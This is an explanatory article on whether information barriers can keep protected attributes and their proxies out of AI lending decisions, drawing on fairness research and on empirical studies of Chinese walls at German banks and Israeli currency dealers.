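# Can information barriers inside AI pipelines keep protected attributes and their proxies out of decisions?

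## What an information barrier does and how information gets past it

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that stop specified information passing from one part of an organisation to another. Banks call it a Chinese wall, a China Wall or an ethical wall, and use it to keep what the lending department knows about a company from the trading desk. In United States small-business lending law, it is called a firewall. An AI pipeline can also contain an information barrier, often to hold back a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids or restricts using as a basis for decisions. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability among the protected attributes in the United States, and adds that the exact list depends on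 the statute.

Suppose a lender has a single loan pipeline, with an information barrier between its analytics side and its decision side. The analytics side is allowed to hold applicants' race, and a fairness team there keeps a database of it to compare approval rates. The decision side, which must not have that attribute, consists of a scoring model and an underwriter. The model produces a score from income, debts, payment history, postcode and a few dozen other inputs. The underwriter reads the score and the rest of the file, then approves or refuses the loan.

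A lender has to avoid using race in its decisions but also has to know whether they differ by race, so it may store a race field that most of the firm is not allowed to use. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) notes that United States law bars race as an input to consumer lending models, yet nobody can check fairness by race without some data about race. Lenders without records often estimate race instead, for example with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surname and address. A lender with real records can measure the gap directly, but it needs a barrier around them. Without one, an applicant's race could appear on the underwriter's screen beside the score, and nobody could later show that it had made no difference. Lenders in the European Union may have less of this data to protect, because the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection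 of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*.

### Three standards for a barrier

Whether the lender's barrier works depends on what it has to achieve. People use the word for at least three different things:

1. Access: nobody and nothing on the decision side can read the field.
2. Noninterference: changing the recorded field, with all else fixed, never changes the decision.
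3. Independence: decisions are statistically independent of the attribute, either overall or among applicants who are alike in legitimate factors such as income and debt.

Access, meaning who can open what, is the standard that a systems administrator can enforce with permissions, separate databases and logs. Purdue University's computer security lecture notes, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, point out that a classic access-control model describes mechanisms that prevent illegal information flow but does not define what the absence of such flow means.

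Noninterference is an attempt at that definition. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) applies the idea to decision programs by treating the protected attribute as the secret. A program P that takes the recorded group g and all other inputs u satisfies noninterference if P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for every pair of groups g₁ and g₂ and every value of u.

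A program can pass this test even though it reads the field. The German government publishes software that computes the wage tax employers deduct from salaries. The software needs each employee's religious affiliation because it also computes church tax, and a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax. It has 35 inputs, 21 of them arbitrary integers, so nobody could check every combination. Teuber and Beckert ran an automated information-flow analysis on the versions for 2015 to 2023 and proved that religion does not influence the wage tax in any of them.

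The reverse can happen too. Suppose the lender's fairness team uses race to compute a "risk adjustment" and sends only the adjustment across the barrier, so nobody on the decision side can read the race field. Testing the scoring model alone would not reveal the problem, because the test holds the adjustment fixed along with the other inputs. But rerunning the whole pipeline with a different race on record changes the adjustment, and may change the decision. A noninterference test therefore has to begin where the lender stores the race field.

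Independence in its overall form, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity or statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group. Its conditional form requires the same rate in every group among applicants who share the legitimate factors. A lender can fully satisfy access and noninterference and still have very unequal approval rates. For example, a lender might approve every applicant who has a certain feature derived from postcodes and reject the rest. If 70% of one group and 30% of another have the feature, those are the approval rates, even though no one can read the race field and altering it changes nothing. Comparing only applicants with equal incomes may not close the gap, because the feature may be more common in one group at every income level.

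Teuber and Beckert prove that noninterference implies equal approval rates if the other inputs are independent of the group. If the program ignores the group g, and the other inputs u have the same distribution in both groups, then each group's approval rate is the average of the same function over the same distribution. Lending data will rarely meet this condition. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged this limit from the start, writing that their approach did not address the inference, "either logical or statistical", of unauthorised information from authorised information.

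The 2023 paper shows how much the condition matters with a toy loan program that decides on the credit score alone. The program comes out as perfectly fair when score and age group are independent. Teuber and Beckert then suppose that the score is the sum of income and a postcode ranking, and that older applicants live in different areas. Under these assumptions, there is a 27% chance that the decision on an applicant just below the age line would have been different had the applicant been just above it. The chance is slightly lower, at 23%, for a program that uses the age group and requires a higher score from older applicants, because this explicit rule partly cancels the effect of the postcode. The causal model is invented, so the percentages don't describe real lenders, but they show that a program that violates noninterference can be closer to independence than one that satisfies it.

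Independence also doesn't guarantee noninterference. A program could approve equal numbers of men and women but give one sex only small loans and the other only large ones, and a statistical check of approval rates would miss the difference. Parity for a group can also hide how people within it are treated. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertiser who meets statistical parity for HIV-positive people as a whole but still turns away everyone with AIDS.

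The conditional form can still let group membership affect decisions if the definition of a "legitimate factor" depends on the group. Teuber and Beckert had claimed that if a program treats people alike within each permitted category, approval rates inside the category must match across groups. They withdrew the claim after Marco Favier supplied a counterexample. With groups A and B and one yes-or-no input, a category could consist of the As who answer yes and the Bs who answer no. A program that approves on "yes" within this category approves every A in it and refuses every B. This still counts as treating people alike, because the category never contains an A and a B with the same answer.

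### Four leak routes

Information about the attribute can reach the lender's decision side in four ways, and they call for different defences.

The simplest way past an information barrier is direct access through a shared store or login. The race table may sit in the same data warehouse as the application files, or a nightly job may copy every column instead of the twelve it should. An analyst who has moved from the fairness team to the modelling team may still have the old password. These are failures of the access standard, and permissions, logs and periodic reviews can reveal them.

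People can also leak information across the barrier. Some staff and functions are "above the wall", meaning they may see information from both sides. Risk management is the usual example. A head of risk who studies approval rates by race and then asks the modellers to move a cut-off carries information across without opening any applicant's record. Access permissions don't prevent this, because the access is legitimate, so the barrier depends on limits to what such people may do and say afterwards.

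A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that is statistically associated with the protected attribute. Proxy reconstruction means recovering the withheld attribute from the inputs that remain, and it can happen even if nobody gains improper access to the attribute or discloses it. Somebody may do it on purpose, by training a model to predict race from the other columns. Perhaps more often, it happens inside the scoring model, which uses any combination of inputs that helps it match past outcomes, including combinations associated with the protected attribute.

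Dwork and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding" for data that contain an attribute several times over, so that deleting the labelled copy leaves the others in place. In their Facebook example, deleting the profile fields for sex and "interested in" would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had found that the stated preferences of his male friends predicted it. When the input is months or years of browsing history, the user and the advertiser may both have no idea which parts reveal the attribute.

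Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs is called fairness through unawareness, and the Stanford course text calls the idea behind it the folk theory of fair machine learning. The standard objection is redundant encoding. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) acknowledges this objection, and the complaint that withholding an attribute may reduce accuracy for every group, but argues that unawareness can still reduce discrimination without necessarily making predictions worse. Both positions can be right, because a model that has to rebuild race from weak proxies will usually do so imperfectly, and an imperfect copy may do less harm than the field itself, although unawareness cannot guarantee this.

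The last route is through downstream features, which are scores, limits, audiences and other outputs that one step computes and a later step takes as input. The "risk adjustment" above is one example. Dwork and colleagues take another from reporting in *The Wall Street Journal* on an advertising network that used browsing history, location and shopping behaviour to sort web visitors into 66 segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a household income a little above $50,000. The network passed the segment to the card issuer Capital One, which used it to choose which credit card to show. An issuer in that position sees a single harmless-looking label but not what went into it. Dwork and colleagues propose leaving the classification to a trusted data owner, under a public rule that similar people must receive similar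 treatment, and letting the company that wants the classification state only its preferences.

Downstream features can carry an attribute even when no step received it. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld attributes such as age and income from two survey and census data sets, then built embeddings, which are compressed numerical summaries of each person, without any prediction target. In the embeddings from their own method, which they offer as a tool for exposing leaks, one axis had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with a withheld attribute. Five standard methods reached at most 0.44 in any linear direction, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the method. A correlation of 0.44 still indicates some leakage, and a linear measure misses whatever a more flexible model could extract. A team that receives such embeddings for customer segmentation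 therefore also receives some information about the withheld attribute.

### How weak proxies add up

A combination of inputs can reveal a person's group even if no single input does. In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, suppose each feature is present in 70% of one group and 30% of the other, independently of the other features within each group. Guessing the group from one feature is right 70% of the time. With three features, the best rule is to go with the majority. All three features indicate the correct group with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the guess is right 78.4% of the time. Five features give 83.7% and eleven give about 92%. A lender that approved applicants on the majority of eleven such features would approve about 92% of one group and 8% of the other, even without access to the race field.

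The share of correct guesses is a poor measure when groups differ in size. If 89% of the people in a data set are white, guessing "white" every time is right 89% of the time but uses no information about any individual. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0, whatever the group sizes. For one feature in the example, a random member of the first group has it and a random member of the second lacks it in 49% of pairs. The two tie in another 42%, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

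| Independent features | Correct guesses of the group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.90 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 0.97 |

Independence within groups is a generous assumption, and correlation between features makes the guess less accurate. If all eleven features are copies of one another, accuracy stays at 70%. If they fall into three bundles of four, four and three, and the features in each bundle always agree, then any two bundles outvote the third and accuracy is 78.4%, the same as with three independent features. Postcode, house price and school district probably behave like one such bundle. If every pair of features has a correlation of r within each group, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to only about 1/r independent features, or about five when r = 0.2.

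However, checking each input's correlation with the protected attribute does not always catch proxies. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) cite a textbook case of three yes-or-no variables in which no variable alone predicts another, but any two determine the third. If the third were the protected attribute, a lender that screened its inputs one at a time would wrongly clear the other two.

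Real data sets vary widely in how well their other columns predict a protected attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from all the other columns. In Adult, a widely used data set for predicting income, they predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, about what seven of the independent features above would give. For age in a German credit data set, the AUC was 0.79, about what two features would give. For race, it was 0.69 in the Compas data on reoffending and 0.68 in Folktables, on employment. How much an unaware model can infer about a protected attribute therefore ranges from little to a great deal, and has to be measured in each setting.

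The same study suggests that proxy strength matters for decisions. Ceccon and colleagues trained income classifiers on Adult without sex as an input, and corrupted the training labels by marking a share of the high-earning women as low earners. They measured how much more often the model correctly classified high-earning men than high-earning women. The gap was 8 percentage points with the original labels, 21 with a fifth of the women's labels flipped and 55 with all of them flipped. Because sex was not an input, the model could only have learned to mark women down through proxies. In Folktables, where race is harder to recover, the corresponding gap went from 5 points to 9, which was not a statistically significant change. The data sets also differ in other ways, but the flipped labels did less damage as the researchers removed the inputs most correlated with the attribute one by one. A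 model trained on a lender's biased past decisions could therefore reproduce the bias through proxies, even without the protected attribute as an input.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory sets the limit on what any barrier of this kind can promise. Write A for the protected attribute, X for everything that reaches the decision side and D for the decision. If A can affect D only through X, then

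I(D; A) ≤ I(X; A),

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a decision can carry no more information about the attribute than its inputs do. This is the data processing inequality. No later step, however sophisticated, can add information about race that was missing from the inputs, so a lender that strips X thoroughly has protected everything downstream. X has to include all that arrives, though: the column that the nightly job copied by mistake, the hint from the head of risk, the segment label from the advertising network.

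The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information a decision can carry about a protected attribute. A lender with very revealing inputs might still approve everybody, and its decisions would then carry no information about race. But a high limit rules out very little. Gupta and colleagues add that the inequality by itself implies nothing about the gap between approval rates, because it limits information, measured in bits. They prove that I(X; A) is always at least as large as a certain function of the gap, and that this function rises as the gap widens. Limiting the information about A in the inputs therefore limits the gap for every possible decision rule that uses them.

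The caps have to be very low. With two groups of equal size, telling them apart completely takes one bit. A single 70/30 feature carries about 0.12 bits, which is just enough to approve 70% of one group and 30% of the other. To guarantee an approval gap of no more than 10 percentage points, whatever the scoring model does, the lender would have to limit all the inputs combined to about 0.007 bits, a sixteenth of what that one weak proxy carries.

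## German banks: lending information that reached the trading desk

Banks have kept information barriers between lending and trading for decades, and supervisors keep records of both loans and trades, so researchers can test whether the barriers work. The barriers cover confidential company information rather than protected attributes. A company might tell its bank, for example, that profits will fall short or that a rival has made a takeover offer, and a trader who knew this could buy or sell the company's shares before the news came out. In *Know Your Customer* (2023, revised July 2026), Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber looked for such trades at banks in Germany and found a pattern that is hard to explain without a leak.

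### Two rules that pull apart

Under the Market Abuse Regulation of the European Union (2024), a person commits insider dealing by using precise, unpublished, price-sensitive information to trade. A bank is a single legal person, so a loan officer's inside information about a borrower could turn every trade the bank makes in that borrower's shares into insider dealing. Article 9 addresses this by providing that merely possessing inside information does not count as using it if the bank meets two conditions. Its internal arrangements must effectively ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade, nor anyone else who "may have had an influence on that decision", had the information. The bank must also not have encouraged or "otherwise influenced" the trader. An authority can still find an infringement if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade.

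The ban on influence is stricter than the access standard and closer to noninterference, because the confidential information must not change the trade by any path through the bank.

The United States has relied more on separating lending from trading. The Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial from investment banking from 1933 until its repeal in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Volcker Rule banned deposit-insured banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading). An expert group proposed a similar ban for the European Union in 2012, but member states could not agree on it, and information barriers remained the main safeguard there.

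Rules on financial stability, meanwhile, require somebody to see both sides of the wall. A bank that has lent a company €75 million and also holds its shares could lose on both if the company fails, and neither the lending nor the trading department can see the total. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the German financial supervisor's minimum requirements for risk management, therefore requires banks to identify, limit and monitor their material risks within a single system for managing the whole bank. Banks must generally limit how much of any one issuer's securities they hold for trading. They must also promptly tell whoever is responsible for a position the relevant limits and how much of them is already used. The trades in the study took place under earlier versions of these requirements, but Haselmann and colleagues describe the same arrangement, with risk management above the wall setting limits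 for both sides.

### How the study looked for leaks

BaFin's records for 2012 to 2017 contain every securities trade by institutions with a German banking licence, whether on an exchange or directly between two parties. The credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lists each company's larger loans every quarter. The two authorities had never linked these data for supervision. Haselmann and colleagues used both datasets to study about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, by 47 banks in the shares of 618 listed German companies outside the financial sector. They also compiled 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports, forecasts, dividend announcements and mergers.

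The researchers counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if, in the quarter before an event, it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. Of the 47 banks, 28 qualified for at least one company, and the five largest accounted for 83% of the relationships. For each event, the researchers calculated how many shares each bank had bought, minus those it had sold, over the previous two weeks. They then compared relationship banks with other banks ahead of the same event, allowing for how each bank usually traded in the company's industry.

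Unscheduled events are the most informative because an analyst can prepare for a scheduled earnings report, but not easily for a sudden profit warning. Most of the tests therefore use unscheduled earnings news, and only cases where the share price moved by more than 2% relative to the market. Such news includes early announcements of results, stand-alone forecasts and unexpected dividend changes.

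### What the trades looked like

If a trader chose at random whether to buy or sell before an event, and again after it, a quarter of the time they would buy before good news and sell afterwards, or sell before bad news and buy afterwards. Across all banks and events, the actual share was 25.7%, barely above chance. For surprising news, meaning unscheduled earnings news with a price move above 2%, the share was 25.8% among banks without a lending relationship. A lending relationship added 6.2 percentage points, bringing the share to about 32%.

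Even relationship banks failed to complete a well-timed round trip about two times in three, as one would expect if lenders know about some events in advance but not most. A relationship raised the chance that a bank traded in the right direction before the news by 9.2 percentage points, from a base of just under 50%.

The timing of the trades is also consistent with lending information reaching the trading desk. Relationship banks traded like other banks until about two weeks before the news, then built up positions in the right direction, and reversed them within a month after good news. The pattern was similar but weaker for bad news, and absent for unscheduled news that moved the price by less than 2%. Before mergers and acquisitions, which companies often discuss with their banks to arrange funding, relationship banks again traded in the right direction, most strongly when the borrower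 was selling a business.

To estimate profits, the researchers valued each position at market prices every day. A bank earned about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a company's shares if it was also that company's relationship bank. Relationship banks had 11 such companies on average, so the extra profit was roughly €4.4 million per bank per quarter. On average, banks lost a little money trading other companies' shares.

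A stricter estimate compares the same bank's profits on the same company in periods with and without the relationship. It gives about €800,000 but is much less precise, and it narrowly misses being statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. The smaller figure is safer to rely on. Both estimates cover only 2014 to 2017 and the 33 banks that reported their holdings.

### Expertise as a rival explanation

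A bank that lends to machine makers may understand that industry well enough for its traders to profit without any leak. The comparison within industries removes some of this advantage. The stronger results for unscheduled news also count against this explanation, since expertise should help most with events that people can prepare for. But a bank could still have special knowledge of one company, so Haselmann and colleagues ran three further tests.

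The researchers first looked at what happened when lending relationships began and ended. A trading edge based on expertise should take time to build and outlast the last loan, whereas one based on what the company confides to its lender should end when the lending does. They measured how much more relationship banks bought before good news than before bad, compared with other banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's shares. The figure was 0.27 during the relationship and about zero outside it. Allowing for chance, the figure for all periods outside the relationship could be as high as about 0.17, still well below 0.27. The estimate for the period after lending ended is less precise, with a range reaching almost 0.3, so some of the edge could have lingered.

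The second test used new loans, because German law requires banks to obtain financial information before they lend. After a new loan that raised the bank's share of the company's borrowing by at least 10 percentage points, the trading effect was about three times as large as in the same relationship at other times. With a much lower threshold of €2 million in new lending, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

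The third test's results are the hardest to explain by traders' expertise. Suppose a bank's borrower is planning to take over a company that does not borrow from the bank. Traders who are experts on the target should do well before any of its news, whereas traders who are profiting from what the borrower told the bank should do well only before the takeover. In joint events, which involve both a borrower and a non-borrower and are mergers or acquisitions in about three-quarters of cases, the bank's trades in the non-borrower were about 20 percentage points more likely to be well timed. Around the same non-borrowers' other events, the difference was slightly below zero and not significant. It is hard to think of a kind of expertise that would help only when a client is on the other side of the deal. However, the sample of joint events is small (742 observations), and the true effect could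 plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

Together, these tests make expertise an unlikely explanation, but they provide no direct evidence of a lender passing a message to a trader and don't show how the information crossed the wall.

### How a credit limit can inform a trader

A loan officer could tell a trader about a borrower over lunch, and Haselmann and colleagues note that banks hold staff meetings attended by both lending and trading staff. But information could also reach the trading desk without any improper conversation. Suppose a bank caps its total exposure to a manufacturer at €100 million. It has lent the manufacturer €75 million, which leaves room for €25 million in shares, and the trading desk holds €12 million.

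1. The manufacturer tells its loan officer in confidence that it will miss its profit target.
2. The credit department raises its private estimate of the probability that the manufacturer will default.
3. Risk management, which sees the rating, the loan and the shares, cuts the cap to €80 million.
4. The bank cannot call in the loan at once, so the room for shares shrinks to €5 million.
5. The trader learns of the new limit and has to sell €7 million of shares.
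6. The trader also notices that the limit has fallen without any public news, guesses why, and may sell the other €5 million too.

Nobody in this example broke an access rule, and the trader never saw the rating. But the limit is a downstream feature, like the fairness team's "risk adjustment", and the barrier fails the noninterference standard because a different rating would have led to a different trade. The sale in step 5 requires no guesswork. The limit is a noisy signal, since risk managers also change limits for reasons unrelated to a particular company, but a weak signal is enough to raise a success rate from 26% to 32%.

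The wording of Article 9 may cover this case. A risk manager who knows about the missed target and sets the trader's limit is arguably someone who "may have had an influence" on the sale. The bank would then lose the article's protection, but the sale would not automatically be insider dealing, because the offence requires use of the information. The bank also cannot easily solve the problem by hiding limits from its traders, because BaFin requires it to disclose them.

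Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they tested the idea indirectly. If risk managers step in when private news threatens an existing position, relationship banks should mostly be closing positions that are about to lose money, which are long positions (shares the bank owns) before bad news and short positions (bets on a falling price) before good news. The table shows relationship banks' extra net purchases in the two weeks before surprising news, in basis points of the company's shares. Negative numbers are extra sales.

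| Position two weeks earlier | Before good news | Before bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.81 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Long | +0.16 | −0.25 |
| None | +0.04 (weak evidence) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The largest effect is that relationship banks closed short positions before good news. Before bad news, they sold shares they already owned but did not open new bets against their borrowers. Tighter limits would produce both results, but they don't explain why banks that already owned shares bought more before good news. A better private rating might have led to a looser limit, but that would only have permitted the purchases.

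Direct conversation between loan officers and traders could produce the same results. A trader with a tip would also want to get out of a losing position first, and might avoid new short positions because they are harder to set up and justify. Separating the two explanations would require the banks' records of when each limit changed. Those records would show whether a well-timed sale came the day after a cut, which would suggest risk management, or without any change in the limit, which would suggest another explanation.

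If limits are part of the problem, moving the traders into a separate company may not solve it. Germany's Bank Separation Act of 2013 gave banks with very large trading businesses until July 2016 to move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary, but risk management had to remain central. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform. This is weak evidence, because the act has many exceptions and the data end only 18 months after the deadline. But the underlying conflict remains, because the stability rules require one office to combine information from lending and trading and act on it, while the trading rules require that its actions reveal nothing to the traders.

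### Signs of concealment

Relationship banks traded their borrowers' shares in ways that would make the trades harder to notice, which a trader selling only because a limit had fallen would have no reason to do. Their timing advantage was about 10 percentage points larger when they had split a position into an above-median number of trades, after allowing for the position's size. This pattern also held within individual pairs of bank and company, so banks seem to have changed how they traded a company's shares once they began lending to it.

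The size of the news also mattered. The next table covers unscheduled earnings news. It shows how much more relationship banks bought before good news than before bad news, again compared with other banks and measured in basis points of the company's shares.

| Share price move on the news | Extra purchases before good news | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 0.03 | No |
| 2% to 6% | 0.34 | Yes |
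| 6% to 10% | 0.40 | Yes |
| Over 10% | 0.03 | No |

Almost all of the prosecuted insider-trading cases in BaFin's annual reports for 2012 to 2017 involved price moves above 10%. Relationship banks may therefore have avoided the events most likely to attract an investigation.

Both findings have more innocent explanations. Splitting an order also keeps it from moving the price, and a bank's compliance staff may guard the biggest secrets more closely, in which case the wall worked better when more was at stake. Neither would fully explain why a bank changed its trading habits for a particular share after becoming the company's lender.

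Other traders appear to have been wary of relationship banks. In over-the-counter trades, where each side knows who the other is, these banks paid about one cent more per share for their borrowers' stock than on an exchange, and received about one cent less when they sold. Prices in each case were measured against the latest trade by a bank without a relationship. One cent is more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before good news, relationship banks' purchases were larger when they traded mostly on exchanges, where nobody could see who was buying, but no such pattern appeared before bad news.

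A supervisor who checks only large price moves would be looking where the study found no effect. Checking smaller cases one at a time would not help much either, because with a success rate of 32% instead of 26%, any single well-timed trade could easily be luck. By a rough calculation, a supervisor would need about 400 events to tell the two rates apart reliably. The companies in the sample each made about one unscheduled earnings announcement a year, so a bank with 11 borrowers would need more than 30 years to reach that number. The leak became visible only when researchers pooled many banks and linked trades to loans, which is why statistical detection matters for audits.

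James Barth, a finance professor at Auburn University, suggested to the economics publication ProMarket that supervisors may also care less about modest gains of this kind, as long as the trading is not too risky. That would make sense for an authority concerned with bank failures, but it would do little to protect investors who sold shares to a bank that already knew the news.

### Earlier evidence on bank walls

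Earlier researchers had mostly studied bank analysts, who publish earnings forecasts and are supposed to use only public information. Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, found that a bank's analysts forecast a company's earnings more accurately after the bank lent to it. Their errors fell by about 17% of the average error, compared with the same analysts' forecasts for other companies and other analysts' forecasts for the same company. The improvement appeared only when the bank was the loan's lead arranger, the role that brings the closest contact with the borrower. Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues (2011), in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research*, also found that analysts at lending banks made more accurate forecasts.

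A bank's interests can affect its analysts even when no information leaks. Lehar and Randl (2006), in *Chinese Walls in German Banks*, examined forecasts for German companies from 1994 to 2001 and found signs that analysts balanced their employers' interests against their own careers. Forecasts are therefore an ambiguous and less direct measure than trades of whether an information barrier worked.

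The main study to find little leakage did use data on trades. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) used brokers' records to test whether investment banks' clients profited from the banks' connections to companies, including lending relationships, and found little evidence that they did. The researchers concluded that institutional investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others could trace.

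The two trading studies conflict less than they seem to, because Griffin and colleagues looked at clients, while the German results come from banks trading for themselves. Haselmann and colleagues also found no significant effect in trades that the German banks made for clients, or in trades that the banks labelled as market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. The effect came from trades labelled as proprietary, where the bank itself keeps the profit.

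## Currency dealers: walls that held, and what regulators enforce

Information barriers between parts of the same banking group seem to have held in the currency market. In *China Walls*, Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024) looked for signs that banks' currency dealers were passing information to investment funds in the same group, and found none. The paper's May 2025 version covers 21 million trades in the Israeli shekel from 2019 to 2024 and includes 7,700 funds and 46 banking groups.

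A currency dealer quotes prices to clients and trades with them, so it learns early who is buying or selling on a large scale. A fund in the same banking group could profit from that knowledge, so banking groups keep a barrier between their dealers and their funds. They have no such barrier between their funds, so the researchers could compare the two cases.

The shekel is convenient to study because the Bank of Israel collects data on nearly all trades in it, including the names of both parties. The shekel market also looks much like the larger dollar market and has the same biggest dealers. Foreign regulators enforce these barriers, chiefly the United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose authority extends to every group in the sample. Israeli regulators don't, because Israeli law already forbids a domestic holding company to own both a dealer and another kind of investment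 firm. A group therefore had little reason to hide suspicious trades from the Bank of Israel.

### How the study looked for leaks

Dealers almost never traded with their own group's funds. Lee and colleagues put the total for such trades over the whole period at $5.51. But a dealer can tip off a fund without trading with it, so the researchers also looked at what funds did when a dealer had valuable information to share. To find those occasions, they selected about 17,000 exceptionally large trades, reasoning that traders place their biggest orders when their private information is most valuable.

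Suppose a dealer makes such a trade on a Tuesday. The researchers compare the trading volume of three kinds of fund:

- A walled-off fund belongs to the same group as the dealer.
- A client fund belongs to someone else but regularly trades with the dealer.
- An unrelated fund has no ownership or trading link to the dealer.

If the walled-off fund normally trades $10 million a day and trades $14 million on Tuesday, it may have had a tip, or there may have been public news that made everyone trade more. The unrelated fund helps to tell these apart. If its volume also rose from $10 million to $14 million, the estimated effect of the link to the dealer is zero. If it rose only to $11 million, the estimate is $3 million. This method is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one fund's change from another's:

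effect = (change in the walled-off fund's volume) − (change in the unrelated fund's volume).

The subtraction removes the effect of public news and of information that spreads through the market after the dealer's trade. It doesn't remove the effect of a source that only the dealer and its sister fund share, such as a data supplier. Lee and colleagues argue that such a source would often prompt the fund to trade before the dealer did. They checked for this and found that the two funds' volumes had moved in parallel before the event day.

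Unrelated funds see the same market prices, so the comparison also cancels out anything a fund could infer from public data and tests only whether information crossed the wall. A wall that passed this test would still not protect a lender against proxy reconstruction.

### Why finding nothing was informative

The table shows how much trading volume changed on the event day, relative to unrelated funds. The unit is the standard deviation, which is based on how much daily trading normally varies.

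| Fund | Who made the large trade | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Walled-off fund | Dealer in the same group | −0.02 |
| Client fund | Dealer it regularly trades with | +1.9 |
| Sister fund, with no wall | Another fund in the same group | +1.7 |

The estimate for walled-off funds has a standard error of 0.04, so the true effect probably lies between about −0.10 and +0.06.

The estimate near zero probably isn't the result of a method too crude to detect a leak. The same method clearly picked up dealers sharing information with regular clients, which earlier studies had shown they do. Lee and colleagues also left out client funds that traded with the dealer on or after the event day, so the increase among client funds can't simply be the other side of the dealer's own trades.

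Sister funds with no wall between them responded almost as strongly as clients did, which suggests that firms in the same group would share information if no wall stopped them. This comparison is weaker evidence, because sister funds may have the same managers or research team, so one decision could produce trades in both on the same day. The response also depended on shared connections. In the December 2024 version of the study, it was 3.15 standard deviations among sister funds that used some of the same dealers and 1.80 among those that did not. A dealer and a fund might therefore share less than two funds would, even with no wall.

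The results also limit how often dealers could have leaked. If walled-off funds that received tips reacted as strongly as client funds, tips after 3% of the large trades would raise the average by about 0.06, the top of the plausible range. Leaks could have been more common only if the funds reacted more weakly. The measure misses some reactions because it adds purchases and sales together. If a fund planned to sell $10 million of shekels but bought $10 million after a tip, the measure would show no change.

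The December 2024 version was less precise. In it, the researchers could rule out only increases above 0.53 standard deviations for walled-off funds, and their estimate for client funds was 0.76, less than half the later figure. The size of the client response is therefore uncertain, but both versions show a clear response from clients and none from walled-off funds.

That earlier version also includes tests for leaks in the other direction, from funds to dealers. When a fund made an exceptionally large trade, dealers in its own group did not trade detectably more, and the researchers could rule out an increase above 0.08 standard deviations. Dealers with which the fund regularly traded increased their volume by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers also found no leaks when they split the sample by firm size, fund type, or crisis and normal periods.

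### What an enforced wall consists of

In a typical wall, as Lee and colleagues describe it, staff on either side have separate entrances and work behind opaque, soundproof partitions. The firm also monitors and records their communications.

Banks and brokers also need a way of noticing when sensitive information has arrived. Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, describes how this commonly works in the United States:

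1. A team working on a takeover or share issue tells a compliance group, often called the control room.
2. The control room judges whether the information is important enough to affect a price.
3. If it is, the control room puts the company on a monitoring list.
4. Compliance staff check trading in the company's securities for signs of misuse.

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act underlies these arrangements. It requires broker-dealers (firms that trade for clients and for themselves) to establish, maintain and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent misuse of confidential information. A firm can break this rule even if nobody trades on confidential information. That makes the rule much easier to enforce than a ban on misuse alone, because individual trades rarely prove misuse. Private lawsuits also help little when the firm that leaks information and the firm that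 benefits have the same owner.

In July 2018, the SEC (2018) announced that Mizuho Securities would pay $1.25 million under the rule for failing to maintain and enforce its wall around orders from companies buying back their own shares. Mizuho had procedures to keep these orders confidential, but for about two years its traders regularly disclosed them to other traders and to customers. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the settlement expressly disclaimed any allegation of unlawful trading.

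### What examiners found at 19 firms

In 2012, SEC staff published a report on information barriers at 19 broker-dealers. The SEC had examined six of the largest, and the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, had examined the other 13. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2012) called it the SEC's first comprehensive statement on the subject in more than two decades.

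Staff above the wall were a particular concern. The SEC (2012) reported that senior executives at some firms might receive confidential information from one unit and oversee another that could profit from it, with few if any restrictions or checks. Some firms kept no record of what they had told these executives, so an investigator looking into a suspiciously good trade would have had no way to establish whether the trading desk's boss already knew the news.

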